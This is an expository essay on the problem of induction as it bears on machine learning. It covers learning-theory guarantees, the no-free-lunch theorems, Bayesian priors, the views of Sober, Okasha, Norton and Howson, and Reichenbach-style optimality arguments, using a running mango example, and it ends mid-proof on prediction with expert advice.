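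### Cross-validation and Bayesian learning

Cross-validation chooses between algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse a simple relative of it, two-fold forward validation. The user trains m algorithms on the first half of the data, which yields m classifiers, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes on the second half. This last step is empirical risk minimisation with m classifiers and n/2 examples, so putting those numbers into the earlier formula gives

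expected risk of the classifier kept ≤ expected risk of the best algorithm + √(ln m / n).

The comparison is with algorithms trained on half the data. With 1,000 examples and ten algorithms, the last term is about 0.048, and with a million algorithms it is only about 0.12. By the same reasoning, keeping the classifier with the *most* mistakes leads to the worst algorithm on the list. Here the list of algorithms serves as the model.

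The result also covers algorithms that have no clear model. A user of nearest-neighbour classification has to choose k, the number of neighbours that vote. Training error is useless for choosing k, because with k = 1 every training example is its own nearest neighbour and the error is usually zero. Forward validation with 1,000 examples can compare all 500 possible values of k, and its expected risk is within about 0.08 of what the best value would achieve.

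Bayesian learning needs a prior, which gives each hypothesis in the model a probability before the data arrive. Suppose the shopper initially thought the rule "soft and fragrant" three times as probable as "yellow and fragrant", and six times as probable as each of the other two rules that fit her record. Her thirty mangoes eliminate every other rule and leave these proportions unchanged, so the four probabilities are now 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The green, soft, fragrant mango is good under "soft and fragrant" and under "fragrant, and yellow or soft", so the probability that it is good is 0.7, and she predicts "good".

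If the prior expresses what she believes, no other prediction can be better by her own standards. An "anti-Bayesian" who predicted "bad" from the same prior would choose the label that the prior and data make less probable. But a second shopper who swapped the first two prior probabilities would arrive at 0.3 and predict "bad", and her prediction would be equally justified relative to her own prior. Colin Howson, a philosopher of probability, based an answer to Hume on this dependence on prior opinion.

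Many users choose a prior for convenience and do not claim to believe it, so they need a different guarantee. Statisticians have proved that if the true distribution is in the model, the Bayesian's predictions approach the best possible ones, under weak conditions and with a suitable prior. But when the model is false and contains a distribution that predicts well, Bayesian learning can fail to settle on that distribution, however much data it gets. Empirical risk minimisation avoids this failure because its guarantee does not require any classifier in the model to be correct.

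### How both sets of theorems can be true

The theorem that every data-only algorithm fails somewhere is compatible with these guarantees. Given enough data for the size of the model F, no algorithm that chooses from F can do much better than empirical risk minimisation with F. So when empirical risk minimisation with F fails badly where another algorithm succeeds, the other algorithm must be using a classifier from outside F. It could itself be empirical risk minimisation with a better model.

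The limit on excess risk is also numerically consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are twice as many kinds of mango as training examples, and the model contains every possible classifier. The limit is then √(ln 2), about 0.83, whatever the sample size. The no-free-lunch theorem for this case describes a situation where the expected risk is at least 0.25, which is well within that limit.

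Wolpert's original theorem is harder to reconcile with the guarantees. It implies that empirical risk minimisation and its reverse, run with the same model, both have an average risk of 1/2 when we average uniformly over learning situations. But the guarantees hold in *every* situation, and they imply that the first rule chooses a classifier close to the best in the model and the second chooses one close to the worst. We therefore need to explain how their average risks can be equal.

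One suggested answer is that Wolpert's theorem is about off-training-set risk, which counts only kinds of case missing from the data, while the guarantees are about ordinary risk. This does explain the small mango examples. Anti-cross-validation could get both untasted kinds right and cross-validation could get both wrong, but kinds that thirty draws missed are probably rare, so the effect on ordinary risk is probably small.

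In larger problems the answer fails, because the two kinds of risk nearly coincide, as in the earlier example with 40 yes/no features and nearly a million training examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the puzzle differently, in an appendix. Suppose that the model in that example contains 1,000 classifiers, so that the limit on excess risk is about 0.002. Under Wolpert's uniform average,

- empirical risk minimisation has an average risk of 1/2 and is within 0.002 of the best classifier, so the best classifier has an average risk of at least about 0.498;
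- the reverse rule has an average risk of 1/2 and is within 0.002 of the worst classifier, so the worst classifier has an average risk of at most about 0.502.

The averages are equal because no classifier in the model does much better than chance. If a trillion kinds of case are labelled at random, any 1,000 classifiers chosen in advance will each be right about half the time, so it makes no difference which one an algorithm picks.

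The same reasoning applies to individual situations as well as to the average. In some situations, the reverse rule does better than chance and empirical risk minimisation does worse. For a problem of this size, the guarantees imply that every classifier in the model is within about 0.002 of coin-tossing in those situations. So Wolpert's theorem is true, but it gives a user no reason to doubt empirical risk minimisation if she has grounds to think her model contains a useful classifier.

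### The bound does not choose the model

Everything now depends on those grounds, and the guarantee does not supply them. The risk of the chosen classifier is the sum of two parts:

risk = lowest risk in the model + excess risk.

The guarantee limits only the excess error over the best classifier in the model. The shopper's two candidate models, one ignoring colour and the other ignoring feel, contain sixteen classifiers each. With thirty mangoes, the limit is therefore 0.21 for both, even if "soft and fragrant" is the right rule and only the first model contains a perfect classifier.

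She could not avoid choosing by merging the models. The merged model would have 28 classifiers, since the four that depend on smell alone belong to both, and the limit would rise only slightly, to 0.24. But two of the 28, "soft and fragrant" and "yellow and fragrant", fit her record perfectly and disagree about the green mango. The guarantee holds whichever of the two she picks, so it gives her no reason to prefer one prediction to the other.

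Choosing the model with the best guarantee does not help either. A model with a single classifier has zero excess risk, since there is nothing to choose between, but that classifier may be wrong about everything. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who concluded that the theoretical results "give no guidance" on selecting the set of classifiers. Sterkenburg agrees, but he thinks the theory still supports expressing what you already know as a small model, to the extent that your knowledge allows it, because small models have stronger guarantees.

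Structural risk minimisation automates part of the choice of model. The user supplies a ranked series of models, and the method trades fit to the data against the simplicity of the model. Sterkenburg (2025) extends his argument to this method, since its guarantee is relative to the series and ranking the user supplies. *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?* (2024) argues instead that a preference for simplicity is justified when it reflects facts about the domain. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but someone has to establish those facts.

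### Does the method assume that the evidence is not misleading?

A reviewer of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's paper objected that empirical risk minimisation is not neutral even before anyone supplies a model. It favours classifiers that have done well so far, which seems to assume that the evidence is not misleading, just as favouring those that have done badly seems to assume that it is. If so, the method has a bias of its own, which also needs justification.

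They reply that these are indeed biases of a kind, but that the learning problem already determines which one is good. The problem includes the i.i.d. assumption, under which a classifier's past error rate is provably a good guide to its future one, so trusting past success is provably the right bias. They therefore refine their claim to say that standard methods are justified relative to a model *and* to the learning problem for which the methods were designed.

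The reply is correct, but it depends heavily on the i.i.d. assumption, which is a uniformity principle in statistical form. The assumption allows any distribution, and the guarantee holds for all of them, but the distribution cannot change over time. This excludes a rule such as "fragrant mangoes are good until Friday and bad afterwards", because under the assumption the date carries no information about taste. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that one can weaken the assumption to stationarity, but not much further. Under stationarity, successive cases may depend on one another as long as the overall statistical pattern stays fixed.

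A simple case shows how much the assumption contributes. Suppose that after the shopper's thirtieth mango the stall changes supplier, and each kind of mango now tastes good exactly when it used to taste bad. A classifier that was wrong 10% of the time is now wrong 90% of the time, and vice versa. The same mathematics as before now shows that the reverse rule, which picks the classifier with the worst past record, comes within √(ln|F| / 2n) of the lowest future risk in the model, while empirical risk minimisation comes equally close to the highest.

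Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that nobody has ever formulated conditions under which the reverse rule does better with the same model. That is right for i.i.d. problems, setting useless models aside. The change of supplier is such a condition, but it falls outside i.i.d. problems. It is far-fetched, but no more so than Hume's own suggestion that the course of nature may change, and the thirty mangoes are equally compatible with the supplier changing or staying the same. The mathematics is therefore a reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation to its reverse only for people who already accept that the future will be statistically like the past.

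### Whether a user can tell if the guarantee applies

The formula with ln|F| is useless when a model contains infinitely many classifiers. Learning theorists then use other measures of a model's richness. The best known is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of cases that the model can label in every possible way. For example, the model of all rules of the form "good if it weighs more than w grams" is infinite, because w can be any number, but its VC dimension is 1. A single mango can be labelled good or bad, depending on w, but no value of w labels the lighter of two mangoes good and the heavier one bad.

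For classification, some algorithm has a guarantee of this type, with a sample size that does not depend on the distribution, exactly when the model's VC dimension is finite. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni took this central theorem of the field to answer one version of the problem of induction, because it gives a precise condition under which generalising from a sample is reliable.

Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, objects that we cannot in general find out whether the condition holds. Zhao proves that no computer program can correctly determine, for every formula of arithmetic that defines a model, whether the model's VC dimension is finite. This remains true even if the program can revise its answer a finite number of times before settling.

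*On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg 2022) gives a construction that shows why it can be hard to tell whether a model's VC dimension is finite. The construction starts with any computer program that prints numbers and builds a model alongside it. Each time the program prints a new number, the model gains the next classifier from a fixed list of all classifiers that give the same label to every case beyond some point. If the program eventually stops printing new numbers, the model is finite, and so is its VC dimension. If the program prints new numbers forever, the model ends up with the whole list, which can label any finite set of cases in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. To tell which of these models have finite VC dimension, we would therefore have to know which programs eventually stop printing new numbers. Watching a program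 run does not settle this, because it might always print another new number later.

Caro (2021) proves similar results for several other kinds of learning and concludes that no general-purpose procedure can check whether a newly proposed model can learn.

Zhao concedes that we can usually tell whether a particular model's VC dimension is finite, but thinks that this only moves the problem to a deeper level, because we still lack a general account of when the VC dimension is finite. That is a fair criticism of anyone who hoped for a single test that would certify every good induction. It matters less to a user with one model, who needs a proof only for that model. Similarly, no general procedure determines whether a program will halt, but programmers can often prove that a particular one does. A user who cannot find a proof can switch to a model for which she has one, and every finite model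 has a finite VC dimension.

The difficulty also differs in kind from Hume's, because whether a model has a finite VC dimension is a mathematical question. Caro and Sterkenburg also show that the standard axioms of set theory, if sound, leave this question open for some models, but observing more mangoes would not settle it either. Hume's argument applies to the empirical question of whether the model contains a classifier that will do well on future mangoes.

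### What remains to be justified

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a local justification and do not claim to have answered Hume. If the shopper has reason to believe that her model contains a good classifier and that the stall's supply will stay the same, then with enough data she has reason to expect good predictions from empirical risk minimisation. To make this justification global, she would also have to justify the model, the i.i.d. assumption and everything else she built into the problem, including her choice of features.

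They expect this to lead to a regress, since each of these assumptions is likely to rest on an earlier induction with its own assumptions. But they add that the regress will "soon, if not immediately" reach assumptions that nobody arrived at by machine learning. The shopper might have used cross-validation to choose between ignoring colour and ignoring feel, but we would then ask why she considered those two options. Her answer will probably involve what growers know about Keitt mangoes, which they didn't learn from an algorithm.

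They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems do not deepen Hume's scepticism, and that the global justification of machine-learning algorithms' conclusions "reduces to the original problem of induction".

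## The view that inductions rest on local facts or prior opinions

If the justification of machine learning reduces to Hume's problem, it matters whether Hume's own argument works. Several philosophers think it wrongly assumes that all inductions share one premise or follow one set of rules. On their view, what a person may infer from her evidence depends on particular facts about the subject matter or on opinions she already held. Sterkenburg and Grünwald build their account of model-dependent algorithms on this idea. Among its defenders, Elliott Sober and Colin Howson think Hume's sceptical conclusion still stands, while Samir Okasha and John Norton think they have escaped it.

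### One assumption for all, or one for each

Every person has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is the mother of everybody. Logicians call the mistaken inference a quantifier-shift fallacy, because it swaps the order of "every" and "some". Sober, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1988 that Hume commits it. Hume has good grounds for saying that

- for every induction, there is some assumption that it requires.

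But his argument relies on the stronger claim that

- there is some assumption that every induction requires,

which he takes to be the uniformity of nature.

In practice, different inductions seem to need different assumptions. The shopper who ignores colour assumes that colour makes no difference to taste. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow can defend the belief with a theory of how planets move. Neither needs the other's assumption, or any assumption about nature as a whole.

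Sober treats appeals to simplicity in the same way. He thinks that scientists who prefer a hypothesis because it is simpler are relying on an unstated empirical theory about their subject, even though they seem to be using a general principle that applies to any subject. If the shopper prefers "soft and fragrant" to "fragrant, and yellow or soft" because the first rule is simpler, she is expressing an opinion about what makes mangoes taste good. In *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, Sober (2002) allows that simplicity may have no global justification.

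A defender of Hume could propose as a shared premise that *at least one* of the local assumptions is true, since each of them implies it. This does not help much, because the premise can be trivial. If one inquirer assumes that colour never affects taste and another assumes that it sometimes does, logic alone guarantees that one of them is right, so the shared premise needs no evidence but also supports no prediction.

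Without a shared premise, Hume's charge of circularity no longer applies directly. The shopper can defend her assumption about colour by appealing to botany rather than to the assumption itself. Sober still thinks that Hume's conclusion survives, because he holds that evidential support is a relation between observations, a hypothesis, and a background theory that connects them. If the shopper keeps defending her assumptions one after another, the series can end in observation only if she reaches a claim about unobserved cases that her observations support by themselves. But if support always needs a background theory, there is no such claim.

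In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton quotes Sober's conclusion that this three-part view "sustains Hume's skeptical thesis, but not the argument he constructed on its behalf". Sober therefore postpones the demand for global justification at every step and never meets it.

Okasha was more hopeful in a 2005 paper on Sober's diagnosis. He thought it would be troubling if all inductive reasoning rested on one enormous assumption that nobody could test, but that pushing the demand for justification back from one local assumption to the next "seems somehow less problematic" (quoted in Sterkenburg and Grünwald). He has a point, since the shopper can test whether colour matters by buying pairs of mangoes that differ only in colour, whereas no purchase would test whether nature is uniform. But her test relies on other assumptions, such as that the mangoes in each pair don't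 differ in anything else that affects taste. She may be able to test each assumption in turn but not all of them together. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think that Okasha's remark settles the matter.

### Scepticism without rules

Okasha had earlier put forward an answer of his own, which concerns rules rather than premises. Okasha (2001), in *What did Hume Really Show about Induction?*, argued that Hume's argument works only against people who follow a fixed inductive rule. His reasoning comes to this:

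1. An inductive rule settles what to conclude from any body of evidence. "Same as yesterday" is a simple example.
2. Any such rule suits some ways the world might be and not others, so to follow it is to assume that the world is arranged in a particular way.
3. Hume can then ask what supports that assumption, and his dilemma gets a grip.
4. But nobody has to follow a fixed rule. An empiricist should hold all commitments about the world provisionally, so she should be ready to change how she responds to evidence.
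5. Someone who follows no fixed rule makes no standing assumption for Hume to challenge.

It may seem that Bayesians are a counterexample, because they do follow a rule. The rule is *conditionalisation*: on learning some evidence E, replace your probability for each proposition A with your earlier probability for A given E, which is

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Suppose you know that someone has rolled a fair die, and then learn that it landed on an even number. Your probability for a six should rise from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3.

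Okasha answers that conditionalisation is not an inductive rule in the relevant sense, because what it recommends depends on the person's prior opinions. For example, three shoppers who each taste thirty mangoes, find them all good and conditionalise on this evidence can still reach different conclusions if their prior opinions differ.

| Opinion before tasting | Probability that the next mango is good |
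|---|---|
| The stall has a fixed proportion of good mangoes, and every proportion is equally likely | 31/32, about 0.97 |
| Every history of good and bad mangoes is equally likely | 1/2 |
| The crate holds exactly 31 good and 31 bad mangoes, in random order | 1/32, about 0.03 |

The first figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives in its article on induction. After g good mangoes out of n, the probability that the next is good is (g + 1)/(n + 2). The third figure comes from counting, since a crate that has lost thirty good mangoes has one good and thirty-one bad ones left. Most people would start to doubt what they had heard about the crate after such a run, but this shopper was certain of it from the start, and conditionalisation never lowers a probability of 1.

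Conditionalisation can lead someone to expect more of the same, the reverse, or nothing in particular. It therefore does not assume that the future will resemble the past, and Hume cannot object that it does.

The same feature limits how far Bayesianism can justify a prediction. Okasha (2005), in *Bayesianism and the Traditional Problem of Induction*, accepts that Bayesianism does not solve Hume's problem in the way that older theories of probability aimed to. He claims only that, in one important respect, the sceptical challenge does not carry over from yes-or-no beliefs to degrees of belief. He therefore rejects Hume's form of the demand for global justification instead of trying to meet it.

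This blocks one route to scepticism but not another, because one can press Hume's dilemma against a single prediction without mentioning rules. If a friend asks the first shopper why she is 97% confident about the next mango, she can cite the thirty good ones and her prior. The friend can then ask what justifies the prior, even if she follows no rule.

Okasha's reply is also less useful in machine learning because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, people there rely on fully mechanical procedures. A program that conditionalises from a fixed prior is a data-only algorithm, so it does have an inductive bias that is open to Hume's challenge. Only the person who chose the prior and can replace it has the freedom Okasha describes.

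Marc Lange raised a different objection, directed at Okasha's claim that inductive reasoning depends on background beliefs about the subject and not on a general uniformity principle. Lange disputes that we are entitled to those beliefs. He adds that the inquiries that matter to the sceptic are those with very little background theory. For example, a traveller who comes across an unknown fruit might not know whether it belongs to one species or several, or whether colour, soil or season affects it. She might eat thirty, enjoy them all, and expect to enjoy the next one. She has no botany to cite, so her expectation seems to rest on little more than the thought that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.

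Philosophers have traditionally reserved the uniformity principle for cases like the traveller's. Okasha regarded such cases as remote from real science, but Lange gives scientific examples to show that they are not. If Lange is right, the local view describes well-developed inquiries accurately but does not remove the need for the uniformity principle altogether. Someone who keeps defending their background beliefs may also be led back to an inquiry like the traveller's, since people once knew as little about mangoes as the traveller knows about her fruit.

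### Facts in place of rules

Norton agrees with Okasha that the modern problem of induction depends on universal rules. Okasha rejected such rules and described science instead as changing opinions or eliminating hypotheses. Norton thinks this gave up too much, because it escaped Hume "at the cost of denying that science infers inductively". He keeps inductive inference and says that facts license it.

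Norton begins his case against universal rules of induction with the most familiar one, that if some As are B, then all As are B. Applied mechanically, this rule mostly leads to false conclusions. For example, some mangoes are green, but not all are. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a generalisation, while in other cases countless instances do very little to establish one. According to Norton's *material theory of induction*, the difference depends on the facts of the particular subject.

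Norton uses the metal bismuth as an example. Chemists find that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C and infer that all samples do. This inference is good because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element are generally alike in whatever determines their melting point. An inference of the same form about candle wax would be bad, however many candles someone had melted, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points, so the fact about elements does not make the inference about bismuth certain.

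The shopper with the crate fits this account too. If the crate holds 31 good and 31 bad mangoes, thirty good ones in a row are excellent evidence that the next will be bad. This inference reverses the "same as yesterday" pattern, but the facts about the crate justify it.

Norton also thinks the traditional problem is insoluble for anyone who wants a universal rule. Such a rule cannot gain support from being applied to itself, because bad rules can be supported that way too. He uses Wesley Salmon's example of a rule to expect the opposite of what has usually happened. This rule has usually failed, so applying it to its own record leads us to expect that it will succeed next time. People who defend ordinary induction by its past success reason in the same way, so this defense cannot distinguish their rule from Salmon's.

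According to Norton, the material theory dissolves this problem. If there are no universal rules of inductive inference, the question of what justifies them does not arise. One can still ask what supports a particular fact, such as the fact that samples of an element are alike, but further scientific research answers that question.

Norton's most detailed illustration starts from the conclusion that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine. The conservation of energy licenses this conclusion, but that principle also needs support. The physicist Hermann Helmholtz reviewed the evidence for it in a popular lecture in the winter of 1862–63. He considered falling weights, springs, expanding gases, heat, chemical reactions and electricity, and found in each case that when one capacity for doing work disappeared, another took its place. For heat, he could rely on James Joule's measurements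 of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Joule's results depended on other facts about heat and motion, which had their own evidence.

Later physics added links between these bodies of evidence. Einstein's equation E = mc² identified mass with energy, so chemists' evidence that mass is conserved became evidence that energy is conserved too. Norton admits that this account reads like a dull chapter in a science textbook, but says this is the point, because the support always comes from ordinary physics or chemistry and never from a general principle of induction.

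Norton calls justification of this kind *distributed*, because it is spread across the sciences. He uses *localized* for the attempt to concentrate the justification of all induction in a few universal rules. His terms can be confusing next to Levi's, because the project Norton calls localized seeks rules that would hold for every inquiry, while his own view ties each inference to a particular subject.

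He compares the search for a single justification to the search for a vital spirit that makes matter alive. Biologists who examined the parts of an organism found only chemical and electrical processes. They concluded that life results from all these processes together, not that nothing is alive.

Norton thus rejects the demand for a single justification for all inductions. But he accepts that each fact that licenses an induction needs its own support, and he expects every proposition in a mature science to have such support. Whether this amounts to a global justification depends on where the chain of supporting facts leads. John Worrall and Thomas Kelly have objected that the chain could never have started from particular observations, and Norton has replied that inquirers can begin with provisional hypotheses. If that reply fails, the material theory has only postponed the demand for a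 global justification.

The philosopher Ruth Weintraub raised a further difficulty by imagining someone who has watched many samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C but has no opinion about whether bismuth is an element. She found it very implausible that this person's general belief about bismuth is justified. Norton replies that his theory concerns logical relations between propositions, not what anyone is entitled to believe. On his account, the evidence supports the conclusion because bismuth is an element, whether or not the observer believes it is.

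This keeps the theory consistent but makes it less helpful to someone deciding what to believe. If colour makes no difference to taste, the shopper's inference is good, even if she only guessed that she could ignore colour. Her friend wants to know whether she has any reason to think colour makes no difference, and the fact does not give her one until she has evidence for it.

### A logic that leaves its premises open

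Howson places the assumption in the person's prior opinions. In *Hume's Problem*, Howson (2000) argues that Hume was right that no sound reasoning leads from observations alone to scientific knowledge. He rejects the common reply that it would be a miracle for physics to predict some quantities to many decimal places if its theories were not at least partly true, although he considers this the most convincing argument for believing in the truth of science. In *No answer to Hume*, Howson (2011) argues that formal learning theory, which studies whether methods of inquiry eventually arrive at the truth, cannot even in principle answer Hume's claim that every attempt to justify induction begs the question.

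Howson nevertheless says that Hume solved the problem of induction, in the sense of discovering what a sound induction requires. Besides the data, it needs at least one independent assumption that gives some of the possibilities consistent with the data more weight than others. The shopper's assumption is the prior that led her to a probability of 0.7 that the green mango was good.

Howson thinks that once a person has such an assumption, the rest of the reasoning is a matter of logic. He follows the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who argued in the 1920s that the laws of probability are laws of consistency for partial beliefs. Suppose, for example, that the shopper gives "the next mango is good" a probability of 0.7 and "the next mango is not good" a probability of 0.5. She should be willing to pay 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the mango is good, and 50 pence for a ticket worth £1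 if it is not. Together the tickets cost £1.20 but pay exactly £1 whatever happens, so we can tell, without knowing anything about mangoes, that her opinions conflict.

On this view, inductive logic, like deductive logic, does not justify its premises. The premises of an inductive inference are the prior and the evidence, and its conclusion is a new set of probabilities. Howson writes that "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out", where a synthetic judgment is one that logic alone cannot establish.

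He even says that inductive inference is *non-ampliative*, meaning that its conclusion does not go beyond its premises, although philosophers often define induction as inference that does. For the shopper whose probability rose to 31/32, the step beyond the evidence was already in her prior. Before tasting any mangoes, she thought the thirty-first would very probably be good *if* the first thirty were, and by tasting those thirty she learned that they were.

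An opinion about a series of results is *exchangeable* if the order of the results makes no difference to their probability, so that "good, then bad" is as likely as "bad, then good". The Stanford Encyclopedia article suggests that an exchangeable prior is a natural way to formalise Hume's principle that the past resembles the future. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone with exchangeable opinions about an endless series reasons as if the results were independent draws with some unknown proportion of good ones, so a run of good mangoes can never make such a person less confident that the next one will be good. The shopper with the crate of 62 could become less confident only because her series had an end.

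Someone with exchangeable opinions may still not learn from experience. The shopper who considered every history equally likely had exchangeable opinions, and her probability stayed at 1/2. The laws of probability also do not require exchangeability. Statisticians have studied weaker versions of it, which permit different predictions from the same evidence. A Bayesian can therefore state many precise uniformity assumptions, but the laws of probability do not determine which she should adopt.

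Sterkenburg describes Howson's position as one form of the "Bayesian establishment view", on which an induction is always justified relative to a prior that nobody can justify absolutely. This view has the same structure as Sterkenburg and Grünwald's defence of learning algorithms, with a prior in place of the model. Howson accepts that nobody can give a global justification, and he offers a conditional one as the most that logic can provide. He also insists that Hume's argument shows only that we cannot derive our scientific beliefs from observation alone, not that relying on science is misguided.

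### Whether to stay faithful to a prior

Ramsey doubted that conditionalisation could justify inductive conclusions, because it turns justified opinions into justified opinions only if the initial ones were justified. Okasha and Lange make the same point. Howson's answer is that he wants to justify the reasoning, which he explicitly distinguishes from justifying the opinions it produces.

de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume’s Problem*, argues that Howson's separation fails by its own standards. Howson did not work his view out in full, so de Canson first reconstructs it with help from Ramsey and Peirce. On this reconstruction, people need to justify only changes to their opinions, as Levi also held. The problem of induction then becomes the problem of how to revise one's opinions when new evidence arrives, and conditionalisation is the proposed solution.

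The objection turns on an ambiguity in the instruction to conditionalise. Take the shopper whose prior and data together give a probability of 0.7 that the green mango is good. The instruction could mean either of two things:

- **Wide scope:** she ought to make it the case that, *if* she has this prior, she ends up at 0.7 after seeing the data.
- **Narrow scope:** *given that* she has this prior, she ought to end up at 0.7 after seeing the data.

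The wide-scope instruction only rules out a combination, so it does not require her to adopt 0.7, because the prior might be at fault. De Canson argues that Howson needs the narrow-scope instruction, since a rule of inference must specify which conclusion to draw from the premises a person actually has.

But conditionalisation is conservative. It removes whatever the new evidence rules out and leaves the rest of a person's opinions as they were. The narrow-scope instruction therefore requires her to stay as close as possible to her prior, and de Canson asks why she should if the prior has no authority. Suppose a superstitious shopper is almost certain that mangoes bought on a Friday are bad, and regards her experience on other days as irrelevant to them. If she then buys thirty good mangoes on other days, conditionalisation requires her to keep this opinion. It is hard to see why she should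 if the opinion was a mere prejudice. De Canson concludes that nobody can justify conditionalisation as a rule of inference without also justifying the priors.

The best-known argument for the narrow-scope instruction has the same weakness. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that someone who plans to conditionalise expects her future opinions to be more accurate than they would be under any other plan. But she calculates this expectation from her prior, so the result gives her a reason to conditionalise only if she has some reason to trust the prior.

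This seems right as a criticism of anyone who thinks conditionalisation prescribes what to believe whatever opinions people start from. It is less clear that Howson must hold this view. De Canson acknowledges that the reconstruction goes beyond what Howson claims, and Sterkenburg notes that Howson did not treat conditionalisation as a core principle of Bayesianism.

The comparison with deduction also favours a more modest reading. Someone who believes that all mangoes are blue and that this fruit is a mango cannot consistently deny that the fruit is blue. But logic does not oblige her to believe that it is blue, and the sensible response is to give up the belief that all mangoes are blue. Howson could say the same about probability. The shopper can recognise that her prior implies that the green mango is probably good given her thirty mangoes, without being obliged to keep that prior.

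On the modest reading, however, Howson's logic settles less than readers may expect from his title, since the shopper cannot use it to show that a friend with a different prior is wrong.

De Canson sees two options for Bayesians who do want advice about what to believe. They can keep conditionalisation and look for a justification of priors, which orthodox Bayesians say little about. Or they can keep Howson's focus on reasoning and give up conditionalisation as the logic of induction. Ramsey took the second option. He judged habits of thought by whether the beliefs they produce are mostly true, or at least "more often true than those which alternative habits would lead to".

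## The view that some methods are globally justified because they are optimal

Ramsey proposed judging a habit of thought by comparing it with its rivals. A comparison that covers future cases seems to require another induction. Some philosophers think one such comparison can be proved in advance. They look for a method that is *optimal*, meaning that it does about as well as any rival in a stated set, whatever happens. An optimal method may still do badly if all its rivals do badly too. But the proof that it is optimal would not depend on the assumption that the future resembles the past, so it might supply the global justification that the local views do without.

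### If any method works, induction does

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the first version of this idea in the 1930s. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, quotes Reichenbach's analogy of a physician who cannot tell whether an operation will save a patient but knows that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". The patient then has a good reason to have the operation. Reichenbach thought we are in the same position with induction.

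His rule of induction was the *straight rule*: if m of the n mangoes so far were good, estimate that the long-run share of good mangoes is m/n. He argued for it as follows:

1. Either the share of good mangoes settles down to some limit as the record grows, or it does not.
2. If it does, the straight rule's estimates approach that limit.
3. If it does not, there is no limit to find, so no method succeeds in finding one.
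4. So the straight rule succeeds if any method does.

However, a method can succeed even when there is no limit to find. Suppose a stall sells one good mango, then two bad ones, four good ones, eight bad ones and so on. The share of good mangoes swings between about one third and two thirds forever, so it has no limit. But anyone who notices the doubling can predict every mango. A clairvoyant could predict a sequence with no pattern, and we cannot rule out by logic that clairvoyants exist.

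Reichenbach replied that the straight rule could also take account of such a person. If her predictions have nearly always been right, the rule estimates that they will go on being right. Sterkenburg (2020) explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that the rule now applies at two levels, to mangoes and to people who predict mangoes, and that Reichenbach never worked out how to combine them. If two thirds of the mangoes have been good and the clairvoyant expects a bad one, it is unclear what the rule recommends.

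Infinitely many other rules also find the limit whenever there is one. One estimates zero for the first million mangoes and follows the straight rule after that. If eventual success were enough to justify a rule, it would justify any estimate the shopper might make from her thirty mangoes.

The same difficulty affects a later argument from formal learning theory. In 2010 Daniel Steel argued that induction is a provably necessary means of being sure to settle on the truth eventually. Suppose the shopper wants to know whether every mango from a stall is good, and will go on tasting them for ever. If she accepts that they are all good until she finds a bad one, she is certain to end up with the right answer. If they are all good but she would never accept this, however many she tasted, she will never reach the truth. So she must be willing to accept it after some number of good mangoes. Steel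 concluded that this answers Hume, because the proof is mathematical and so not circular. Howson replied in *No answer to Hume*. Whether or not Howson's reasons succeed, the proof does not settle whether the right number is thirty or thirty million, so it does not help the shopper decide what to conclude from the mangoes she has tasted.

### Weighting methods by their record

A guarantee that covers the short run would be more useful. Computer scientists have proved several since the late 1980s, in a field called prediction with expert advice. They separate Reichenbach's two levels. One set of methods predicts the mangoes, and a further method combines those predictions based on how well each method has done so far.

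Copying whichever adviser has the best record can do much worse than that adviser. Suppose the shopper has two advisers, one who always says "good" and one who always says "bad", and she must say one or the other herself. However she chooses between them, there is a possible history of the stall in which every mango turns out to be the opposite of what she says. She is then wrong every day, although one of her advisers is right at least half the time. So no all-or-nothing rule is optimal.

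She can avoid the problem by hedging. Let each method give a probability that the next mango is good, and let her do the same:

1. She gives each method i a starting weight w(i), so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Each morning she averages the methods' probabilities, using the current weights.
3. Each evening she multiplies each method's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, and rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

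For example, suppose two methods have equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to "good". She predicts "good" with probability 0.7. If the mango is good, the weights become 0.64 and 0.36. If the methods assign the same probabilities the next day, her probability rises to 0.76.

To compare methods we need a way of scoring them. The *log loss* of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/4 costs two. Her *regret* against method i is her total loss minus the total loss of method i on the same mangoes. The guarantee is that, on every possible sequence and after any number of days,

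regret against method i ≤ −log₂ w(i).

The proof, which Sterkenburg also gives in his chapter on Solomonoff induction, is short:

1. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The total loss of method i on a sequence x is therefore −log₂ Pᵢ(x), where Pᵢ(x) is the product of the probabilities that it gave to the outcomes in x.
2. If we leave out the rescaling, method i has weight w(i)Pᵢ(x) after the sequence x. On each day, the probability that the mixture gave to what happened equals the new total weight divided by the old total. When we multiply these fractions together, everything cancels except the final total. So the mixture's product is P(x) = w(1)P₁(x) + w(2)P₂(x) + … , with one term for each method.
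3. None of these terms is negative, so P(x) is at least as large as any one of them: P(x) ≥ w(i)Pᵢ(x).
4. Taking −log₂ of both sides, the mixture's loss is at most the loss of method i plus −log₂ w(i).

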